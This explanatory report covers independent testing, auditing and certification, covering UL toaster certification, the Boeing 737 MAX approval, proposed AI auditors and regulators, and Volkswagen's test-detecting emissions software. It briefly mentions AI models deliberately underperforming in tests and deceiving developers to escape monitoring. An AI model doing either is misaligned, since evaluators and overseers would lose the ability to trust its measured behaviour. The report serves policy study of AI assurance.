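# Independent testing, auditing and certification of AI: who does it, what makes it credible, and what it can tell buyers

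## Who does what when outsiders check a product's safety

In third-party assurance, outsiders check what a company says about its product. Laboratories, auditors, certifiers, public inspectors and academic researchers do this work on things as different as aircraft, medicines, meat and company accounts. Assurance here means justified confidence, so that people who rely on a claim have good reason to believe it even though they cannot check it themselves. The practice is new in artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI systems still do most of the checking, while governments, insurers and business customers look for evidence that does not come from the seller.

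### The buyer's problem

The economic case for outside checks starts from the fact that sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) works out the consequences using used cars. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value the same car at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so all cars sell at a single price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars they value at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of ½ and is worth ¾ to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then refuse to sell. At any price *p*, the average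 quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only 3*p*/4 to buyers, so no cars are sold.

The same argument applies to safety as to quality. A maker who spends money on a safer product cannot charge more for it if buyers cannot see the difference. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen in AI, with careful developers paying for safety work and less careful ones making similar claims for less money.

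Real markets seldom collapse as completely as the one in Akerlof's model, and he listed some of the reasons. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand, and licences set a minimum standard of skill for doctors and barbers. But guarantees and brands do less for safety than for ordinary quality. A toaster's guarantee rarely covers damage to the kitchen. Customers also learn little from their own experience about a fault that affects one unit in a million, so somebody has to look for it before it does harm.

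### First, second and third parties

NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, sorts checks by who carries them out. The first party is the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both. A kettle maker that tests its own kettles is making a first-party check, while a hotel chain that tests them before ordering is making a second-party one. ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, considers a laboratory independent if it has no interest in the organisation supplying the product and no user's interest in the product itself. A laboratory can meet that definition and still get its income from the manufacturers whose products it tests, as most do.

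*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), describes the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker states that its product meets the requirements. This first-party check is generally suitable where a faulty product would do little damage, where the law punishes false declarations, or where somebody can remove bad products from the market. The case for a third-party check is stronger when fewer of these conditions hold.

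### The chain of roles

Outside checking involves about ten kinds of work. One organisation may do several of them, but the checking fails in a different way depending on which kind is left out.

Researchers discover hazards, often without being asked. If no researchers are looking, a hazard remains unknown or known only to the company that noticed it.

Standards bodies turn known hazards into written requirements and test methods. Without such standards, each tester measures something different, and nobody can compare a pass from one tester with a pass from another. An incomplete standard can also mislead. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe.

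Testers measure the product. Without them, claims that it meets a standard go untested. Auditors examine records, practices and claims against stated criteria, because a good laboratory sample is weak evidence about the quality of units made later. Without audits, a company can pass its tests once and then let its practices get worse.

Certifiers weigh the evidence and issue a formal statement that the product, process or company meets the standard. Without this statement, buyers have to interpret the test reports themselves.

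Accreditation bodies assess whether a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. Without them, Akerlof's problem applies to certifiers as well as products, because buyers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lax one, and the lax one is cheaper and more pleasant to deal with.

Regulators can make checks compulsory, punish false claims and order products off the market. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most to hide can stay out. But regulators have tended to act late. Brundage and colleagues note that approval of medicines before sale became compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people.

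Insurers price the remaining risk. If they do not, a careful company saves nothing on its premiums, and nobody may be able to compensate victims. Incident investigators work out why harm happened and publish their findings for researchers and standards bodies to use. Without investigators, the same accident can happen again at another company.

The last group is the buyers, whose choices fund the rest. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organisation now known as UL, as an example of how this can work without compulsion. Companies volunteer for certification, and pay for it, if customers avoid goods that lack it. If buyers ignore the mark, companies get no return on what they spend on certification.

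### A toaster, from standard to mark

The basic terms are easier to keep apart with one product in view. Take an ordinary pop-up toaster on sale in the United States.

UL's standard UL 1026 sets safety requirements for many kinds of household cookers, including protection against overheating, according to UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*. A revision published in January 2016 added that if a toaster's main control fails to cut the power, a second, separate control must do so at most 30 seconds after the longest normal toasting time.

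A maker may leave out the second control if the toaster passes a fire test described in Intertek's *Standard Update for UL 1026*. The tester disables the means of switching off the heating element and runs the toaster four times for 30 minutes each, with one slice of white bread in the first run, a full load of bread in the second, and frosted pastries in the third and fourth. The pastries must be strawberry-filled and hard-frosted, weigh about 52 grams, and contain 15 to 17 grams of sugar. The tester repeats the four runs with a second toaster. Two layers of cheesecloth hang 203 millimetres above the slots, and the toaster fails if the food or the cloth catches fire.

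That is a test, which people who work on AI would call an evaluation, meaning a measurement of what a system does or tends to do. The result is only information. Carnahan and Phelps, who follow the international vocabulary ISO/IEC 17000, stress that testing does not include any statement that the product conforms.

The statement comes with certification. UL Solutions, which runs the certification business, describes the process in *FUStart* (2023), its guide for manufacturers. The applicant submits the toaster, and engineers test and inspect it. UL Solutions then authorises the factory to apply the UL Mark, sometimes only after an inspection of the first production run. Intertek, a rival, tests to the same UL standard and issues its own mark, called ETL. The mark on the toaster therefore means that a third party has decided that this design, made in this factory, meets this standard. It does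 not cover hazards that the standard leaves out.

Surveillance means checking whether a certificate still holds after it has been issued. For electrical appliances, UL Solutions' engineers usually visit the factory at least four times a year, normally without warning. In a toaster factory, they compare the toasters on the production line with the construction on file, and review calibration records, the factory's own test results and component records. If they find a mismatch, they report it in writing, and the maker must correct the affected toasters, remove their UL markings or scrap them.

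UL Solutions calls these visits inspections, but checking the records is close to an audit, which ISO/IEC 17000 defines as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging it against requirements. A clearer example is an audit of a company's quality management under ISO 9001. The resulting certificate covers how the company manages quality and is not proof to a buyer that the toaster is safe.

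Accreditation is a check on the laboratory rather than the product. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, does the same job when it recognises private laboratories for products used in workplaces. Carnahan and Phelps report that OSHA holds these laboratories to two international standards, one for laboratories and one for product certifiers, adds its own policies and audits the laboratories afterwards. OSHA also publishes the sites and test standards for which it recognises Intertek, so anyone can look up whether that recognition covers a particular test. The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditation bodies, a first-party statement. Peers from other organisations may also assess them.

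The system also adapts to new knowledge, but slowly. When the toaster rule came in, Intertek's *SUN*, a notice to its clients, announced a review of every existing listing and the suspension of any that did not comply by 19 September 2017. A later Intertek notice appears to give an effective date of 24 November 2020, nearly five years after the rule was published.

### The same roles in AI

All ten roles have at least a counterpart in AI, but some of them amount to a single organisation or a plan.

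| Role | Bodies at work on AI in late 2026 | How well filled |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | University groups; Apollo Research | Many people, mostly with public access only |
| Standards bodies | NIST; CEN and CENELEC in Europe | Active, with much still in draft |
| Testers | METR; UK AI Security Institute | The strongest role, but small |
| Auditors | METR for some reviews; AVERI for methods | Thin |
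| Certifiers | Schellman | Mostly for how companies manage AI |
| Accreditation bodies | No established one for auditors of frontier developers | Nearly empty |
| Regulators | European Commission's AI Office; some US states | New |
| Insurers | AI Underwriting Company | Thin |
| Incident investigators | AI Incident Database, which keeps records; METR on occasion | No permanent investigator |
| Buyers | Government purchasers; large companies | Interested, with little to rely on |

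Testing has the best record so far. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has gone further and reviewed companies' risk assessments. Yet at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

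Company leaders have since called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the idea and set terms, most of which would be familiar to a financial auditor. Under these terms, a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings.

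Auditing is further behind. *The Launch of AVERI*, by co-founder Miles Brundage, describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as a think tank that develops audit methods and runs pilots, not as an auditor. Its funders include an AI insurer and some current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives, and no donor provides most of its money. Brundage calls AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one.

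The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. They put the best existing work at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Demand for audits may exceed what auditors can now offer. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

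It is mostly unsettled who will vouch for those auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this question about the White House deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it. That is a reason to discount her enthusiasm, but the gap remains. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. California has moved in this direction with SB 813, which Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes as a measure to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

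Insurance and incident investigation for AI are hardly more developed. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, but insurers need data on losses to price a risk, and that data is scarce.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm but does not investigate them. Researchers can use the reports to check their own work, as Brundage and colleagues did when they compared their list of risks with the 300 latest entries. When somebody hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, METR investigated. Stan reports that METR's inquiry used credits that OpenAI paid for, and puts the cost of one such investigation at $400,000. Aircraft accident investigators, by contrast, do not normally depend on a company in the industry for their working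 materials.

Evaluators' ties to groups other than AI companies also matter to the public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. Such ties do not show that a measurement is wrong, but they can affect which risks an evaluator chooses to measure. Having several evaluators with differing views, as the letter demands, would help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public.

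### Three differences between AI and a toaster

A toaster has one job, so its standard can specify which pastry to test it with. A general-purpose AI model drafts contracts, writes software, answers medical questions and runs other programs, often for customers its developer has never met. A good result in one use is weak evidence of how the model will perform in another. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of the developer combined with separate checks in each risky setting, such as a hospital. They add that when a company builds on another developer's model, an audit of that company is fully credible only if the model has been audited too.

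AI products also change after sale. A toaster stays as the factory made it, so UL's engineers need only confirm that new units match the old description. An AI company can change the model, the surrounding software or the safeguards while customers keep using the same product under the same name. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, letting it lapse when those conditions no longer hold, and using automated monitoring between full audits. This would be like UL's surveillance but much more frequent. At the end of 2025, outside assessments of AI were still one-off. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A rule that took nearly five years to reach toasters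 would arrive after several generations of AI models had been replaced.

The third difference, and the hardest to remove, is that there is no agreed measure of an AI system's safety. Two laboratories will usually agree on whether cheesecloth has caught fire. AI evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. A benchmark score can mislead because the questions have leaked into the training data, or because the tasks do not capture the quality the benchmark is named for. Red-teaming depends heavily on the team's skill, so a clean result may only mean that the testers were not very good. Capable models might also deliberately underperform in a test, a problem that does not arise with appliances.

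Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards, which state what a product must do, over design standards, which state how to build it. For example, a performance standard for water pipes sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the metal. Such a standard needs a test method that people trust, and there is none yet for AI safety in general. An outside assessor can report a narrow result and the conditions under which it held, or can examine the company's security, its internal tests and how it decides on releases. Brundage and colleagues favour doing both, since some risk comes from models that a company uses only internally.

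## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A public authority must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). People who want governments to control the release of AI models often cite this system as an example. The FAA had decades of experience and a detailed rulebook when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

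### Three approvals and the checks that follow

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer writes plans for showing that the design meets each rule through analysis, laboratory tests and test flights. For the 737 MAX, this took about five years, from Boeing's application in January 2012 to the FAA's approval in March 2017. Boeing asked only to amend the certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967, so many unchanged parts of the design could stay under older rules.

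The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which the FAA issues once it accepts that the factory and its quality system can build accurate copies of the approved design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. By contrast, toasters are not certified individually, and their factories get only occasional inspections.

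The checks continue after delivery. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures and defects to the FAA. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same type may share, it issues an airworthiness directive, and owners must comply or stop flying the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States. It is a separate agency with no regulatory powers, and it is free to criticise the FAA. For accidents elsewhere, the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and investigators from the country where the aircraft was designed take part.

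Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, so software gets no certificate of its own. The FAA assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, because the hazards are in the software's surroundings, not in the code.

### How severity sets the standard

Engineers first list the failure conditions, which are the ways the aircraft's systems could go wrong and the consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts these conditions into five classes and limits how often each condition may occur. Under a standard called DO-178C, the class also determines how much care developers must take with any software involved.

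| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
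| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from. The calculation assumes that society will accept one accident from system failures in every 10 million flight hours, and that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among those conditions gives each a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours. The figure of 100 is an assumed round number. According to the FAA, the limits date from the Concorde programme, and regulators have kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

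The FAA does not approve a design just because the calculated probability of a catastrophe is low. It requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept that a single failure is too rare to count. It also limits the risk from faults that can go unnoticed. In one of its worked examples, two faults would cause a disaster if they occurred together, and their combined probability is one in a billion. The design still does not comply, because one of the faults can go undetected for 1,000 hours and the chance that it is already present is 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000.

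These calculations suit parts that wear out. An engineer can use the records of other pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, but a software fault is present from the start and causes trouble only in particular circumstances. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all the states they might enter. It relies instead on "development assurance", a disciplined way of working that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of a failure become worse.

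DO-178C sets out that discipline for software. Developers of level A software must meet 71 objectives, and 30 of those require a check by someone who did not do the work, though this person is often a colleague. The totals fall to 69 objectives at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision in the code both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Regulators accept level A work as a reason for confidence in the software, but nobody can convert a level into a failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours.

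### What a clean test record can show

A short calculation shows why regulators need this other evidence. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and testers run *n* independent trials that represent real use. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

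Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, so they can use 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

By the same formula, testers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

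Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with an AI model and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

AI developers can run more tests than aircraft makers can, because conversations are much cheaper than flights. A developer could run three million conversations, and if none failed, the bound would fall to 1,000 failures in a billion. But the developer would need a way to judge three million transcripts correctly, and the trials would have to be independent and representative. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 10,000. Real users also include people who are trying to defeat the safeguards, and when one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. A developer can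 learn little about this risk from a random sample of ordinary conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random testing and red-teaming give very low confidence by the standards of critical systems.

### How the 737 MAX was approved

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, some months after Airbus announced a more economical version of the A320. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In certain steep manoeuvres the engine housings added lift, so the pilot's control column felt lighter as the nose rose, which certification rules do not permit. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

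Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual conditions, when a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) coincided with a high g-force, as in a tight turn at speed. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. But test flights revealed similar handling problems at low speed, near a stall, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilot had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

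Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, and it kept that class after the expansion. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react within four seconds, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee in September 2020. The company knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic. In September 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator trials had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure behind it. That failure would also set off a stall warning and confuse the crew with conflicting speed and altitude readings.

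Every later check depended on this classification. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited a design with one sensor, but it did not apply to a failure that Boeing had classified as major.

The FAA might have challenged the assumption, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Delegation means that a regulator lets a company's own staff or a private body carry out checks on its behalf. American aviation has used it for decades because the FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every design. Selected Boeing employees made findings for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX by November 2016. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which the House committee published,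 39 per cent of the delegated staff who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

Poor information made the problems with delegation worse. In October 2019 a panel of American and foreign regulators found that Boeing had not fully updated its certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had also asked the FAA in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem similar to the older 737, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch.

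On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had misaligned a replacement sensor by about 21 degrees, and its false readings caused the MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

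Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, the missing information in the manuals, the bad repair and the crew's handling of the emergency. The House committee put most of the blame on Boeing's technical assumptions and its management's lack of openness, and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

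Bloomfield and Rushby see the crashes as an extreme case of a common pattern. They know of no modern airliner accident in which the software failed to do what its specification required. Accidents come from earlier mistakes, such as overlooking a hazard or writing the wrong requirement. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so more testing of the code against that specification, even at level A, would not have revealed that the specification was dangerous.

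### The reform law and what came after

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA approves each employee who does the work it delegates to manufacturers, and can fine companies that interfere with those employees. Before it delegates findings on a new and critical design feature, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. In its 2024 guidance, which carries out another part of the law, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

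The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once per event. It also required pilots to train in a simulator.

Boeing's problems continued after the 2020 law. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had refitted it without four bolts. This was a production failure, which a sound type certificate cannot prevent. In response, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. In February an expert review called for in that law found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety, and said that delegated staff could still face retaliation.

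The FAA has since begun to return certification work to Boeing. In 2019 it had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. In November 2025 a federal judge granted the Justice Department's request to dismiss the criminal case over what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS.

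### Machine learning in the cockpit

Software engineers who follow DO-178C trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no particular line of code makes it recognise a runway. Aviation regulators have responded by starting with narrow uses.

EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems until later. A manufacturer would have to define the conditions in which the machine-learning component is meant to work, such as runway type, weather and light. The manufacturer would then have to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the trained model performs well on data not used in training, and that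 somebody will monitor it in service. EASA scheduled a second proposal for 2026, to fit these general requirements into the existing rules for each part of aviation.

The FAA separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. In a passage quoted in the newsletter *Static vs. Dynamic*, the agency says that a manufacturer can establish the safety of a fixed system during design and validation, and that monitoring then becomes part of the aircraft's ordinary safety programme. The newsletter overstates the case when it adds that a fixed system can be tested exhaustively. The FAA doubts that this is possible even for many conventional systems, and a camera can produce far more different images than anyone could test. But if the model is frozen, the evidence still applies to the system in use.

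### An aviation authority for AI

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed an FAA-style regime for the most capable AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private organisation under government supervision, would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks.

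This was firmer than Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but said nobody yet knew what standards to use. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors, contrasts the two positions.

A framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay gives the details. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the uncensored report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying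 whether the company had hidden too much and whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions.

Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, and that a common industry fund might pay them.

The proposal is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must approve an airliner before it enters service, but the framework does not require an evaluator's approval before each release. The agency would act after a violation, for example if the evaluator had too little access or found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. One safeguard Anthropic offers to lawmakers would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that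 restriction, an aviation authority could not have grounded the 737 MAX based on its own analysts' forecast. In some ways the proposal is closer to an audit of a company's accounts, with a regulator backing the auditor, than to type certification.

In November 2026, Amodei developed the idea further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would combine testing and auditing with evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

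### Does the comparison hold?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to any such agency. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval, that China would not accept the same limits, and that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei answers that his proposals exempt smaller companies. Kahn points out that restaurants and carmakers compete under safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than American ones.

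The worry about queues is more serious than this exchange suggests, because aviation dealt with them by delegating checks to manufacturers. A regulator that lacks staff can make companies wait or let them check themselves, as the FAA did with most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. An AI agency would probably start out weaker than the FAA. *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staff member, expresses doubt that the current administration has the technical experts to write a good safety standard soon. Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but Anthropic says that a mature group of them does not yet exist.

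The most basic technical objection is that AI has no agreed failure conditions. In aviation, everyone agrees that a crash is catastrophic, and engineers can work backwards from it to the parts that might cause it. Anthropic's four dangers are a start on a similar list, but "loss of control" is a category, not yet an event that a tester could look for. Anthropic is more specific about the incidents that companies must report, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but it doesn't set an allowed probability for any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in a rival proposal from OpenAI, for which most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors had still to be created.

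Bloomfield and Rushby propose a public assessment of hazards across many typical uses of AI, including everyday ones, since a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people suffer it. They also regard the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. Britain made that decision for nuclear power after a public inquiry, and a government could do the same for AI. But aviation's probability figures would not work well for deliberate misuse, because the FAA applies them only to hazards that can be treated statistically, and attackers do not strike at random. For such threats, nuclear regulators define the worst attack that a plant must withstand, and an AI regulator could take the same approach.

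Open-ended use is harder to deal with, because the FAA judges software as part of a known aircraft and a general-purpose model has no equivalent setting. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to work with the companies that build applications, and to surround the model with simpler protective systems, which they call guards. In a nuclear plant, a guard can watch a few measurements such as temperature and pressure and shut the reactor down without modelling the core in detail. Guards should work well where checking an answer is easier than producing it, for instance when an AI model controls a machine with known physical limits. Nobody has an equally simple way to tell whether a conversation about biology is helping a student or a terrorist. The aviation approach therefore fits AI in a defined job better than it fits the general-purpose models that Amodei wants to regulate.

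Amodei concedes part of this. He warns that a fixed list of requirements could take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance work while missing some of the largest risks, which Anthropic has seen happen with its own voluntary rules. He also thinks future systems may need stricter controls, more like those on nuclear material than those on aircraft.

The last difficulty is that AI systems are updated often. Aircraft change too, and a manufacturer must get approval for changes to a certified design, with more scrutiny for larger ones. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. Anthropic would require a new public safety document when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has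 materially weaker safeguards. Under either scheme, somebody has to decide which changes matter, as Boeing did when it quadrupled the power of MCAS and still rated the hazard as only "major".

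## Volkswagen's emissions tests and the outside researchers who exposed them

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them. Its engineers knew that the cars broke the American emissions limit and designed them to pass anyway, whereas the 737 MAX had passed its checks largely because of a wrong assumption about pilots. Regulators in Europe and the United States missed the deception for years. The first solid evidence against the cars sold in America came from a small university team that was not looking for cheating.

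### How cars reach the market

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A new car must meet more than 70 requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' briefing paper *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). A national authority grants the approval, which is then valid in every member state. Testing organisations accredited by the authority, called technical services, carry out the tests and may do so on the manufacturer's premises. The manufacturer hires and pays the technical service. It can also choose which country to apply in, so a strict authority may lose business to a lenient one.

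The United States has no such approval for safety. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some of them for testing, investigates defects and orders recalls. Consumer crash-test ratings are separate from both systems.

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a car until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity for it. According to a U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts, which Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, the manufacturer's application includes results from the published federal test and a list of every device that changes how the emissions controls work, with a reason for each. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates. Regulators in both Europe and the United States had therefore approved Volkswagen's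 diesels before sale, although much of the American evidence came from the company.

### Software that recognised the test

The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a pattern of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. Because the pattern is fixed and public, laboratories can compare one car with another, but a manufacturer can also program a car's computer to detect it.

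The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. For model year 2007 and later, the EPA cut the permitted amount by more than 90 per cent, and diesels had to meet the same limit as petrol cars. Volkswagen wanted to sell large numbers of diesels in America. In 2006 its engineers concluded that they could not build one that met the limit and would attract enough buyers, so they wrote software to defeat the test.

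The software compared how the car was moving with the standard test patterns. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the signals the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the car used its full emissions controls. Otherwise it reduced them, and NOx emissions rose to up to 35 times the limit. When some engineers objected in late 2006, a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught.

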